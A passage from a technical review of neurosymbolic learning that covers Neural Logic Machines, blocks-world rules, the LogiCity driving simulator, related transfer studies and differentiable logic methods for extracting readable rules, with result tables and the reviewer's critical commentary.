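Dong and colleagues wrote out part of a blocks-world strategy by hand to show how much the network has to learn. Their rule ShouldMove picks out blocks that are free to move and have a misplaced block somewhere below them. "World" means either the current scene or the target scene, and each block has an ID number and two coordinates. With one correction, the nine rules are:

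```
1. IsGround(x)           ← for all y: not Below(y, x)
2. SameXAbove(x, y)      ← SameWorldID(x, y) and SameX(x, y)
                           and Above(x, y)
3. Clear(x)              ← for all y: not SameXAbove(y, x)
4. Moveable(x)           ← Clear(x) and not IsGround(x)
5. InitialWorld(x)       ← for all y: not SmallerWorldID(y, x)
6. Match(x, y)           ← not SameWorldID(x, y) and SameID(x, y)
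                           and SameX(x, y) and SameY(x, y)
7. Matched(x)            ← there exists y: Match(x, y)
8. HaveUnmatchedBelow(x) ← there exists y: SameXAbove(x, y)
                           and not Matched(y)
9. ShouldMove(x)         ← InitialWorld(x) and Moveable(x)
                           and HaveUnmatchedBelow(x)
```

The correction is in rule 1. The published version defines the ground as the object below everything else, but the input contains two grounds at the same height, one per scene, so no object fits this definition. Mistakes like this are easy to make, which makes learning such rules from examples attractive.

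In the running scene, a is on b, and b and c are on the ground. If the target has b on c, with a and c on the ground, then only c is already in the right place, so rule 7 holds for c and fails for a and b. ShouldMove is true for a, because a is clear and has the misplaced block b under it. It is false for b, which is covered, and for c, which has no block below it.

Once a is on the ground, ShouldMove is false for every block, but b still has to go onto c. The rule doesn't cover this move because b has no misplaced block below it. A complete policy also has to recognise that b itself is in the wrong place, that it belongs on c, and that c is ready for it. Dong and colleagues say that their nine rules are only part of what the task requires. The network had to learn all of this from rewards, the auxiliary predictions and the hand-built link between each block's two copies.

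### More objects, but no longer chains

An NLM needs four layers to compute the nine rules. Layer 1 computes the pair relations in rules 2 and 6, layer 2 computes rules 1, 3, 5 and 7, layer 3 finds the pairs where x is above an unmatched y, and layer 4 computes the remaining rules. A tower of 30 blocks needs the same four layers as a tower of three, because the input already specifies which blocks are above which.

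The other tasks share this feature. A maternal great-uncle is an uncle of one's mother, whether the family has 20 members or 100, and the graph tasks fix the path length at four or six edges. In path finding, the distance to the target is capped at five steps in training and four in the tests, which limits the number of deduction steps. The agent also moves one node at a time and then looks again, so after its first step in a test the target is at most three steps away.

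The 2019 experiments show that the learned rules work with more objects when the chains of reasoning are no longer than those in training. They did not test longer chains, on which the fixed-depth Logistics network of Mao and colleagues failed. They also gave every input fact as exactly true or false, except in one experiment with images of digits.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still cites the NLM results as encouraging evidence of generalisation from small to large problems in structured settings. It recommends testing when such structure helps and how the benefit depends on whether the built-in knowledge holds in the new setting.

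### The missing graph network

Dong and colleagues did not train a GNN on any of these tasks. They quote a published GNN result of 99% on a path-finding task posed as questions in text, which is a different and easier problem because the network learns from correct answers instead of rewards. For the Differentiable Neural Computer, a network with an external memory, they quote 81.8% at finding a person's maternal great-uncle and 55.3% at finding shortest paths. It was tested in similar but not identical set-ups, so we can't tell from these numbers which design generalises better.

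Xiao and colleagues later filled part of the gap. They trained graph networks on the family tasks with 20 people and tested them with 100, using GraIL for relations and its underlying network for properties of one person:

| Task | Graph network | NLM |
|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 100% | 100% |
| Has a sister | 97.05% | 100% |
| Grandparent | 99.95% | 100% |
| Uncle | 97.87% | 100% |
| Maternal great-uncle | 54.67% | 100% |

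On four of the five tasks, the NLM leads by at most three percentage points. The grandparent score is surprising, because Luo and colleagues' ordinary GNN scored only 64.8% on families of 80. GraIL probably does better because it labels people by their position relative to the pair in question, which gives it information about three people at a time that an ordinary GNN lacks.

The graph network does little better than chance on the maternal great-uncle relation, and training on families of 2,000 raised its score only to 71.29%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's restriction to pairs. The length of the chain could also explain it, since a great-uncle is four links away (mother, grandparent, great-grandparent, great-uncle) and an uncle is three. Their experiment doesn't separate the two. A GNN on pairs of people would be a fairer comparison because it can express the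 same rules as a breadth-3 NLM, and it did as well as the NLM in Luo and colleagues' grandparent test.

### Making training easier

Dong and colleagues call the difficulty of training an open problem and ask for something simpler than a curriculum. One response, Differentiable Logic Machines, replaces the network's small MLPs with readable logical operations. It mastered the maternal great-uncle relation in 70% of runs.

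He and colleagues tried reusing what a network has already learned across sequences of tasks that share parts. In the graph sequence, the network first learns whether a node has a red neighbour, then whether two nodes are exactly two edges apart, then whether a node has a red node at that distance, and finally whether it has several such nodes. The shared stack of NLM layers keeps its weights from task to task, while each task's output layer starts from random weights.

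With four random seeds per task, the loss fell faster in networks trained on a sequence of tasks than in networks trained on each task separately. The difference was small in the arithmetic tasks, which were easy anyway, and clear in the tree and graph tasks. The first task in each sequence showed no difference, since there was nothing to reuse yet.

When training on a later task changes the shared layers, the output layers of earlier tasks no longer match them, and the loss on those tasks rises. Mixing examples from earlier tasks into the new training prevented this. In one case, training on a later task helped an earlier one. The loss for recognising the root of a tree had stopped falling, but it dropped to zero while the network was learning to tell whether two nodes are an odd number of edges apart.

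He and colleagues' blocks-world experiments show how much the 2019 results depended on their curriculum. With six blocks and a reward mainly for reaching the goal, networks trained on one task at a time found the goal too rarely to learn a useful policy. He and colleagues therefore trained networks on 50,000 recorded moves per task from a planning program, mixed with random moves. Reusing earlier layers made no difference in the first three of the five tasks. In the two hardest, networks that reused them learned much faster, and some networks trained from scratch never found the best policy. These experiments measure how quickly a network learns at a given problem size, such as graphs of 30 nodes, but not whether reused predicates carry over better to larger problems.

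Hara and Watanabe offer some evidence on when reuse helps. Only one of their ten runs learned a provably correct rule for "y is a sister of x". They then gave that one rule to ten new networks as an input, and all ten learned "x has a sister". But reuse is no guarantee. For paths of at most six edges, they supplied proved rules for paths of at most two and at most four edges, so the network only had to combine them, and still just two of ten runs succeeded. (Dong and colleagues' six out of ten isn't directly comparable, because it counts runs with a low training loss instead of proved rules, on a different kind of graph.)

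In a separate experiment on two very simple tasks, Hara and Watanabe used a checker to search for cases where the learned rule was wrong, and added those cases to the training data. The number of successful runs out of ten rose from five to eight on one task and from two to five on the other. This method resembles the 2019 curriculum's pool of failed problems, but the checker must be given the correct rule, which is rarely available when the aim is to discover it.

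For decision tasks, rewards can be made more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) uses heuristics from planning programs to estimate how far a state is from the goal. A policy can then receive feedback on a move that brings it closer, long before it first reaches the goal. An NLM learns to improve on these estimates for problems of different sizes. Planning programs need a formal description of the actions and their effects to compute the heuristics, whereas Dong and colleagues' networks worked without one.

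## Testing transfer to new combinations of agents

The 2019 tests mostly added more blocks or more relatives of the same kinds. A driving policy also has to handle new combinations of familiar agents. Bowen Li and colleagues built the simulator *LogiCity* to test this. It keeps the traffic rules the same between training and testing but changes the set of agents. NLMs had higher success rates than the other neural networks in every setting, but some of those leads are small enough to be due to chance, and in the harder settings the NLMs failed in more than 70% of episodes.

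### A city run by rules

A LogiCity world consists of predicates, rules and agents, and a user can change each of them independently. Each agent has fixed properties, such as car, bus, ambulance, old, reckless or "tiro" (novice), and a priority that determines which agent has right of way. The set of agents in a city is its agent configuration. The same rules work in two cities shown in the slides for *LogiCity*, one with two trucks, an ambulance and an ordinary car, and the other with an ordinary car, two old pedestrians and a police car.

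Pedestrians walk between houses, offices and stores, and cars drive between garages, gas stations and stores. A path-search program plans every route in advance, so an agent only has to choose among four actions: Slow, Normal, Fast and Stop. Each time step works like this:

1. The simulator finds which agents are within each agent's limited field of view.
2. It computes the truth value of every predicate for those agents.
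3. A solver called Z3, which looks for truth values that satisfy a set of logical formulas, works out the action that the rules prescribe.
4. All agents move, and the simulator updates the map.

During testing, a learned policy replaces the solver for one agent, while the solver still controls the others. Those agents react to what the policy does. If the policy's agent speeds up and reaches an intersection first, the others yield, but if it arrives late, it has to wait. In one test episode, two policies made different choices early on, and by step 125 their agents were in very different traffic.

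### A new mixture under old rules

The full list has 13 rules, seven for Stop and three each for Slow and Fast. These two concern ambulances and police cars:

```
Stop(x) ← not IsAmbulance(x) and not IsOld(x) and IsInInter(x)
          and IsInInter(y) and IsAmbulance(y)
Stop(x) ← not IsAmbulance(x) and not IsPolice(x) and IsCar(x)
          and not IsInInter(x) and not IsAtInter(x)
          and LeftOf(y, x) and IsClose(y, x) and IsPolice(y)
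```

IsInInter means that an agent is inside an intersection, and IsAtInter means that it is waiting at one. Under the first rule, an agent inside an intersection stops if an ambulance is also inside, unless the agent is old or is itself an ambulance. Under the second rule, an ordinary car away from intersections stops if a police car is close on its left.

In Li and colleagues' example of a held-out combination, the training cities contain an ambulance with pedestrians or a police car with pedestrians, and the test city contains an ambulance with a police car. Suppose the controlled agent is an ordinary car in an intersection, with the ambulance also in the intersection and the police car close on the controlled car's left. The ambulance rule applies, but the police rule doesn't, because the controlled car is in an intersection. The right action is Stop, as it would be without the police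 car.

All seven Stop rules have the same form, with conditions on x and on one other agent y. If Bodyₘ(x, y) is the truth value of the conditions in rule m, then

$$\mathrm{Stop}(x)=\max_{y}\ \max_{m}\ \mathrm{Body}_m(x,y).$$

So the right answer for a mixture is the "or" of the right answers for each neighbour alone. An NLM can compute this in two layers at breadth 2. Each rule body is a plain conjunction, so the first layer can compute all seven as pair predicates. The second layer takes the maximum over y and joins the results with "or". A network that has learned the seven rule bodies exactly will obey the Stop rules in any mixture, including ones it never trained on.

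The test is therefore well suited to an NLM. It tests new mixtures of agents rather than larger numbers of them. A test city can contain more agents of some kind than the training city (four old people instead of two, in one example), but the simulator's limit of five agents means the policy never has to handle more than four neighbours at a time.

### The Safe Path Following task

In this task, the network has to bring its agent to the goal over an episode of roughly 50 to 100 steps. It receives the truth values of the predicates but not the rules. The task has four modes:

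| Mode | Predicates of arity 1 | Predicates of arity 2 | Length of flat vector | Actions under rules | Conditions in longest Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 2 | 85 | Stop | 5 |
| Medium | 8 | 4 | 140 | Stop | 6 |
| Hard | 11 | 6 | 205 | Stop | 8 |
| Expert | 11 | 6 | 205 | all four | 8 |

The last column counts the conditions in the longest published Stop rule that uses only the predicates of that mode.

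Trajectory success is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal, breaks no rule and takes at most twice as many steps as the oracle, a program that knows the true rules. Decision success is the share of episodes in which at least one rule comes into play and the agent never breaks any, whether or not it reaches the goal. Li and colleagues consider trajectory success the most important measure. They also report a score, which is the agent's average total reward minus the average for an agent that acts at random. In hard mode, the reward includes penalties of 10 for breaking a rule and 3 for running over time, and smaller penalties for actions.

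Decision success alone can mislead, because in the first three modes the rules only require stopping, so a policy that never moves breaks none of them. Comparing it with trajectory success helps explain failures. If decision success is 0.90 and trajectory success is 0.50, then in at least 40% of episodes the agent obeyed every rule but ran out of time. Trajectory success can also exceed decision success, because an agent may reach its goal without any rule applying. This is how random driving succeeds in 7% of easy episodes with a decision success of zero.

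### Learning from the oracle's driving

In the first set of experiments, the networks learned to copy the oracle's actions from 100 recorded trajectories, a method called behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues compared them with two symbolic search systems, Popper (the system of Cropper and Morel) and MaxSynth, and with hierarchical rule induction, which uses a neural network to find explicit rules. Each entry gives trajectory success and then decision success over 100 test episodes:

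| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLM | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.38 |
| MLP | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.19 |
| GNN | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.39 | 0.19 / 0.32 |
| Hierarchical rule induction | 0.37 / 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.15 | conflicting rules |
| MaxSynth | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
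| Popper | 1.00 / 1.00 | timed out | timed out | timed out |

In easy mode, symbolic search solved every episode, so a neural network isn't needed for rules this simple. The NLM broke no rules in this mode, so all 25 of its failures came from running out of time. One likely cause is that it stopped when no rule required it. A policy that does this can get stuck, because it keeps choosing Stop until the traffic around it changes.

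Hierarchical rule induction did best in medium mode. In hard mode the NLM had the highest trajectory success, but it led the GNN by 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16 based on 100 episodes each. Its lead over the MLP was 0.12, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23, so that difference is more likely to be real.

In hard mode, the NLM did worse than both the GNN and MaxSynth on the other two measures. Its decision success was 0.27, compared with 0.39 for the GNN and 0.60 for MaxSynth. Its score was 2.00, compared with 2.19 for the GNN, 2.96 for MaxSynth and 9.63 for the oracle. MaxSynth obeyed the rules far more often, but in at least 45% of episodes it did so without arriving in time. The NLM led on all three measures only in expert mode, where it scored 0.99 and the oracle scored 4.33.

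In easy mode, the GNN did much worse than the MLP, even though the GNN applies the same weights to every agent and the MLP doesn't. The likely reason is how the GNN handles relations. Li and colleagues based it on GIN, the summing network from the triangle-counting test, which in its original form treats all links alike. Such a network would struggle to distinguish "y has priority over x" from "y is about to collide with x". The gap between the NLM and this GNN therefore doesn't show whether an NLM transfers better than a GNN designed for several relations.

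The comparison with symbolic search depends on a time limit. Li and colleagues stopped Popper and MaxSynth after 300 seconds, the average training time of the other methods. With two variables, and counting negated conditions, the number of possible rule bodies grows from about 270,000 in easy mode (five conditions) to 8.6 million in medium mode (six) and 4.6 billion in hard mode (eight). Popper's timeouts show that it is slow on these problems, but it might still find the exact rules if given hours instead of minutes. A few hours of search would be acceptable for a policy that someone trains once and uses for years.

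The NLM's size can't explain its low scores in hard mode. It had four layers and breadth 3, more than the Stop rules need, so some setting of its weights gives perfect decisions, but training didn't find it. This may be partly because there was too little data. The 100 trajectories contain perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 decisions, with one labelled action each, and a rule about buses and pedestrians may matter in only a few of them. Dong and colleagues trained on at least 50,000 examples per relation, with a label for every object or pair.

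### Learning from rewards

In the second set of experiments, the policies learned by trial and error. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and then takes the action with the highest value. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and a target that includes the reward r just received:

$$\Big(r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)^2$$

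Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards, set to 0.99 as in the 2019 experiments. If the penalty for breaking a rule is 10 points and the best value in the next situation is 2, the target is −10 + 0.99 × 2 = −8.02.

The ordinary DQN computes its values from the flat vector with an MLP. Li and colleagues built a second version, NLM-DQN, by putting an NLM in front:

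1. The program turns the flat vector back into tables. In hard mode, that gives 11 lists of five numbers and six tables of 25.
2. The NLM computes eight new predicates from these tables.
3. The program keeps only the values for the controlled agent.
4. One MLP converts these values into Q-values for the four actions, and another estimates the Q-values of the next situation for the target.

The MLPs never receive the raw facts about the other agents, so anything that matters about an ambulance has to reach them through the NLM's predicates. All policies trained for 200,000 steps:

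| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLM-DQN | 0.53 / 0.96 | 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.35 |
| DQN | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| PPO | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| MB-shooting | 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.11 |

PPO is a common method that adjusts the action probabilities directly. MB-shooting learns to predict what happens next, uses those predictions to compare 100 random action sequences, and picks the best. A2C and DreamerV2 never exceeded a trajectory success of 0.12.

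The clearest evidence for the NLM is its lead over DQN, since the two share the same learning method and the same training reward:

| Mode | Lead in trajectory success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 |
| Medium | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Expert | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.17 |

The lead is convincing in easy and hard mode but could be chance in the other two. In expert mode, NLM-DQN is only 0.02 ahead of MB-shooting. The intervals reflect only the limited number of test episodes, which they treat as independent for the two policies. They leave out variation between training runs, which may be larger. Li and colleagues report repeated runs only for their continual-learning experiments. In the 2019 blocks world, six of ten NLM runs never passed their final exam, so a second run of NLM-DQN could easily give quite different results.

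The comparisons with PPO and the other methods are weaker still. Li and colleagues found that different methods needed different rewards to work at all, so they tuned the penalties for breaking rules and running late separately for each method. Any difference in results may therefore come partly from how well each method was tuned. They also used results in validation cities to choose which saved version of each policy to test. Those cities contain different agents from the training cities, so this choice favours versions that cope with new agents. The comparison is still fair in this respect because every policy was selected the same way, but someone with data from only one agent configuration couldn't select policies like this.

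Much of the benefit comes from the predicates. When Li and colleagues gave DQN a labelled map of its surroundings instead of predicates, its trajectory success fell from 0.35 to 0.12 in easy mode and from 0.09 to 0.01 in hard mode, even though the map contains all the information a perfect policy needs. In easy mode, replacing the map with predicates added 0.23, and replacing the MLP with an NLM added another 0.18. In hard mode, the NLM added more than the predicates did.

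In one hard-mode test scene, two pedestrians were in an intersection and an ambulance was waiting at it, a combination that never occurred in training. DQN chose Normal, and NLM-DQN correctly chose Stop. One of the simplest rules in the list makes most agents stop at an intersection while anyone is inside it. If that rule applied here, the ambulance was irrelevant, and DQN failed to apply a familiar rule when the combination of agents was new. However, this is only one scene, and Li and colleagues picked it to illustrate the difference.

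### How much the change of agents costs

Li and colleagues also compared results on the training agents with results on the test agents, in medium and hard mode. Every method did worse with the new agents, but the logic-based methods declined less. The reported drops range from 24% to 54%.

These numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. They average trajectory success and decision success, so an overcautious policy can look better than it is. The test configurations are also more complex than the training ones, so some of the drop may come from complexity rather than novelty. The oracle solves every test episode, but a network might still do worse in these cities even if it had trained in them. Training a second copy of each network on the test agents would separate the two effects, because any gap between the copies would come from the change of agents.

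The continual-learning experiment tested adaptation to new rules. Li and colleagues trained networks in easy mode, then gave them increasing amounts of data from medium mode, which adds three predicates (IsBus, RightOf and NextTo) and longer rules. Over three random runs, the NLM reached its best result with 30% of the medium-mode data. This fits He and colleagues' earlier finding that NLM layers trained on one task speed up learning on related ones. It is evidence that an NLM needs less new data when the rules change, but a policy that meets an unfamiliar mix of vehicles has no new data to learn from.

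Other groups have had little opportunity to check any of this. Scopus, a citation database, lists only 13 papers that cite *LogiCity*.

### Other tests with changed teams and numbers

Many policies have a fixed input size, which is again the most basic obstacle to transfer. *Vejde* (2025) presents a method for training one policy on planning problems with different numbers of objects. Its experiments randomly divide each domain's ten problems into training and test problems and average the results over five such divisions. This is an improvement on LogiCity, whose results depend on one choice of test agents. The MLPs in *Vejde*'s experiments were not tested on new problems, because each one fits only a single problem.

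*Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025) compares a relational method with QMIX, a standard way of training teams of agents. The researchers couldn't use QMIX in the dungeon task because the number of agents changes. In a taxi task, the relational method started with a policy for transporting two passengers and learned to transport four. The researchers attribute this transfer to the relational representation. But the policy kept training on the larger task, so the experiment measures how much the earlier training helps, while Dong and colleagues and LogiCity tested networks without further training.

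*FORM* (2025) reports a similar head start. It uses reward machines, small diagrams of states that track an agent's progress through a task, and writes their conditions in first-order logic instead of naming each object. Policies trained on a task with two yellow objects learned the versions with four and six much faster than policies trained from scratch. A single policy for the whole task failed in a new environment, but when each part of the task had its own policy, the researchers could keep most of the policies and retrain only the ones that no longer worked.

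A team of agents doesn't always need retraining when its size changes. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026), researchers trained a team of four agents to collect objects, then gave a copy of one agent's policy to every member of teams of three, four and five. In the team of four, replacing the individual policies with copies reduced the reward by 7.07% and the number of objects collected by 6.73%. That is a small loss, given that training a team of five from scratch took 50,000 episodes. The test changes the number of agents but includes no new combination of different policies, because every agent runs the same one.

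*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) tested mixed teams and provides evidence against the need for special structure. In IPPO, each agent trains its own policy with PPO and treats its teammates as part of the environment. These agents worked well with teammates whose policies they had not encountered in training. A training scheme that rotated the teammates did about as well but needed more data. Rewards in this environment vary a lot, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference between the two methods. The change was also milder than in LogiCity, because the teammates behaved in new ways but the task stayed the same.

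Explicit rules don't automatically transfer either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracts rules from robots trained in a small warehouse and checks how often those rules apply in larger and harder ones. Only the rules for loading stayed reliable in every version. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies less on its rules, using partial rules from simple gridworlds to guide training in harder ones. It makes the recommended actions more likely during exploration and adjusts the Q-values, but rewards in the new environment can still correct an incomplete rule. The method did better than a strong baseline built on reward machines.

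Several of these results could come from policies that rely on shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests for such policies by making small changes, mostly simplifications, to Atari games. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a policy can play well by watching the paddle instead of the ball. Earlier work had found this shortcut in both symbolic agents and ordinary deep networks. Blüml and colleagues therefore made a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the player.

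Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent did worse than in the original games. SCoBots, which reason about objects instead of pixels, had the smallest drop, at 20%. This supports the idea that object-based input helps, although IMPALA, a network that works from pixels, still scored above expert humans on average in the changed games. In a separate study, 128 people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then adapted to the changed version far better than the agents did.

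The Pong shortcut, moving to the height of the other paddle, is a rule about objects. An NLM could represent it as easily as the right rule, and training on ordinary games would not favour either rule. Changing the set of agents in LogiCity can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut depends on which agents are present. The solver steers the other agents by the same rules in every city, so a policy that relied on that behaviour could pass the test and still fail among drivers who break the rules.

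## Getting rules that people can read

A trained NLM contains no written rules, and looking for its largest weights doesn't help much, because a weighted sum can depend on many small weights. Suppose a unit with 64 inputs outputs true when at least 32 of them are true. Writing its rule with "and" and "or" takes one clause for every choice of 32 inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ clauses. Ignoring some weights gives a shorter rule, but that rule differs from the one the network uses.

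Methods that produce readable rules use weights only to choose among logical parts. After training, they keep the part with the largest weight and discard the rest. The number of weights needed depends largely on whether the parts are whole rules or single conditions.

### Weights on whole rules

Differentiable ILP, which Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced in 2018, learns a weight for each candidate rule. A person supplies a template such as P(x, y) ← Q(x, z) and R(z, y), and a program fills it in every possible way. If the available relations are father, mother, son and daughter, there are 4 × 4 = 16 candidates. A softmax function turns their weights into positive shares that add up to 1. The program then runs forward chaining with all the candidates at once and mixes their conclusions according to the shares. Training increases the shares of the candidates that lead to right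 answers, and those with the largest shares become the learned rules.

The number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the rule. Zimmer and colleagues count one weight for each combination of predicates that could serve as the rule's conditions. With 32 predicates, that is 496 weights for two conditions and 35,960 for four. Giving each place in the rule its own weight for each predicate takes only 64 and 128. The shares can also stay spread over several rules. If three rules end up with shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the mixture may work well while the top rule alone does not.

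Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), by Zhengyao Jiang and Shan Luo, extends differentiable ILP to learning policies. Its rules have actions such as Move(x, y) as their conclusions, and it learns the weights from rewards. In Zimmer and colleagues' tests, it learned three simple tasks with a few blocks and sorted 97% of ten-number lists. It ran out of memory on lists of 50 numbers, on path finding with only ten objects, and on the full blocks world with only ten blocks.

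### Searching without weights

Cropper and Morel's system, Popper, searches through explicit rules, so it has no weights to interpret. Besides the pruning described earlier, when a rule misses a positive example, Popper skips every more specific version of that rule, because adding conditions can't make it cover that example. It tries small rule sets first, which keeps the result short.

A single wrong label can make this kind of search fail, because the correct rule then no longer fits all the examples. MaxSynth, a later system, minimises the size of the rules plus the number of errors. The two rules for Placeable contain four predicates, counting the heads. With one mislabelled example, their score is 4 + 1 = 5. Adding a third rule of two predicates to fit the wrong label would raise the score to 6, so MaxSynth keeps the correct rules despite the error.

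Both systems need labelled examples, which in LogiCity were the oracle's recorded actions. Zimmer and colleagues note that it is unclear how to extend such searches to learning from rewards.

### Weights on single conditions

Hierarchical rule induction, which several of the same researchers published in 2022, still uses templates, but very general ones. It arranges them in levels, so that a rule can use predicates invented at lower levels. It learns a list of numbers for each predicate and for each open place in a template. The more closely the two lists match, the larger the predicate's share of that place. This avoids learning a separate weight for every combination, but the method can only learn rules that fit its templates.

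Differentiable Logic Machines (DLMs) have no rule templates. They keep the NLM's tables and its expansion, reduction and permutation steps, but replace each small MLP with a soft "and" or a soft "or". In Zimmer and colleagues' usual set-up, each of these combines two conditions. For each condition, the unit learns a number θ for every available predicate P and converts these numbers to shares:

$$w_P=\frac{e^{(\theta_P+G_P)/\tau}}{\sum_{P'}e^{(\theta_{P'}+G_{P'})/\tau}},\qquad Q=\sum_P w_P\,P$$

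Here G is random noise, τ is a setting called the temperature, and Q is the mixture of predicates that stands in for the first condition. A second set of shares gives Q′ for the other condition. The two operations are then

$$\mathrm{AND}=Q\,Q',\qquad \mathrm{OR}=Q+Q'-Q\,Q'.$$

When every share is 0 or 1 and the inputs are true or false, these are the ordinary "and" and "or". The available predicates include negations, computed as 1 − P, and the constants True and False. The constants let a unit copy a predicate to the next layer, since "P and True" is P.

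A DLM needs more layers because each of its units can join only two conditions. It takes three layers to join eight conditions, which an NLM unit can do in one. Zimmer and colleagues used nine layers for the maternal great-uncle and six-edge path tasks.

### Pushing the shares towards a single choice

Nothing in the loss function requires the shares to settle on one predicate. Zimmer and colleagues therefore start training with a lot of randomness and gradually reduce it. They also use dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Their settings for learning from labelled examples were:

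| Setting | Start | Multiplied repeatedly by | Approximate end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature τ | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Scale of the noise G | 1 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Dropout probability | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |

Early in training, the noise makes the network try different predicates instead of settling on the first one that helps. Lowering the temperature τ then increases the differences between the predicates' shares. If one predicate's θ is 3 higher than another's, its share is about 20 times as large at τ = 1 and about 400 times as large at τ = 0.5.

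Across the ten family and graph tasks, with five runs each, 95% of runs produced an extracted rule with a perfect test score. This fell to 58% without the noise and to 70% without dropout.

### Extracting a rule

To extract the rule, the program replaces each set of shares with its largest member and each soft operation with the ordinary logical one. It then works backwards from the output and keeps only the predicates that the output depends on.

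Take Moveable in the scene where a rests on b, and b and c rest on the ground. Suppose an "and" unit has learned these shares:

| Condition | Shares |
|---|---|
| First | not IsGround 0.90, not Clear 0.05, True 0.05 |
| Second | Clear 0.90, IsGround 0.05, True 0.05 |

Its output before and after extraction is:

| Object | Q | Q′ | Soft output | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
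| a | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
| b | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |

The extracted rule is Moveable(x) ← not IsGround(x) and Clear(x), as it should be.

Extraction can also break a network that works. Suppose a policy should allow moves to the floor or to a block's goal position, and one condition gives each of these two predicates a share of 0.5. Good moves then score 0.5 and bad ones 0. Zimmer and colleagues choose actions with a second softmax at a temperature of 0.01, where a difference of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring move e⁵⁰ times as likely as the other. The soft policy would almost never make a bad move. The extracted policy would keep only one of the two predicates and lose half its good moves.

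The network for grandparents shows what a successful extraction looks like. The program had seven lines, several of them repetitive (such as "P and P"). Zimmer and colleagues simplified it to three:

```
IsChild(a, b)       ← IsSon(a, b) or IsDaughter(a, b)
Link(a, b, c)       ← IsChild(c, a) and IsChild(b, c)
IsGrandparent(a, b) ← there exists c: Link(a, b, c)
```

IsChild(a, b) means that b is a child of a, and Link is a clearer name for the predicate that the network invented. The rule correctly identifies b as a grandparent of a if b has a child c whose child is a. Some extracted programs are harder to read. The one for uncles has 14 lines, compared with two for a handwritten definition, and includes a condition that requires IsMother(a, b) to be both true and false.

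### Readable relations at little cost

On the ten relation tasks, readability cost nothing in accuracy. The best DLM scored 100% on every task, including families of 100 people and graphs of 50 nodes. More runs also succeeded:

| Task | NLM runs that succeeded | DLM runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Maternal great-uncle | 20% | 70% |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 60% | 90% |
| Uncle | 90% | 100% |
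| Next to a red node | 90% | 90% |
| Each of the other six | 100% | 100% |

With ten runs per task, these gaps are suggestive at best. If the two designs were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as the great-uncle gap would appear by chance about 7% of the time, and one at least as large as the six-edge path gap about 30% of the time. The NLM figures also match the 2019 graduation rates, which depend on the training loss, whereas Zimmer and colleagues define success as a perfect score on test problems. Still, replacing the MLPs with logical operations did not make these rules harder to learn.

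Weights on single predicates are not enough to ensure this. The system dNL-ILP also has them, but its rules take a much freer form and can combine predicates of any arity. It never reached a perfect score on six of the ten tasks, although Zimmer and colleagues had to choose its settings themselves. They blame the freedom of its rules, which leaves too little structure to guide training.

Training a DLM takes more time and memory than training an NLM, but running the extracted rule takes less:

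| Task and stage | NLM time | NLM memory | DLM time | DLM memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent, training | 1,357 s | 70 MB | 1,629 s | 382 MB |
| Grandparent, testing on 100 people | 17 s | 6,093 MB | 10 s | 1,002 MB |
| Two outgoing edges, training | 2,522 s | 844 MB | 3,238 s | 1,372 MB |
| Two outgoing edges, testing on 15 nodes | 9 s | 4,342 MB | 3 s | 254 MB |

The savings come from extracting the rule, because before extraction a DLM with two conditions per unit should need roughly twice as much computation as an NLM of the same size. The extracted rule for grandparents still uses tables of triples, so its memory use grows just as fast. Going from 50 to 100 people increased it about eightfold, from 124 to 1,002 megabytes. Extraction therefore allows larger problems, but only to a limited extent. On the two-edge task, the NLM ran out of memory at 20 nodes, while the extracted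 rule still ran at 35.

### Readable policies are harder to learn

Learning from rewards is where readability becomes expensive. These are the average rewards of each method's best run:

| Task | NLRL | NLM | DLM, not forced to be readable | Readable DLM, from rewards | Readable DLM, from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Stack | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
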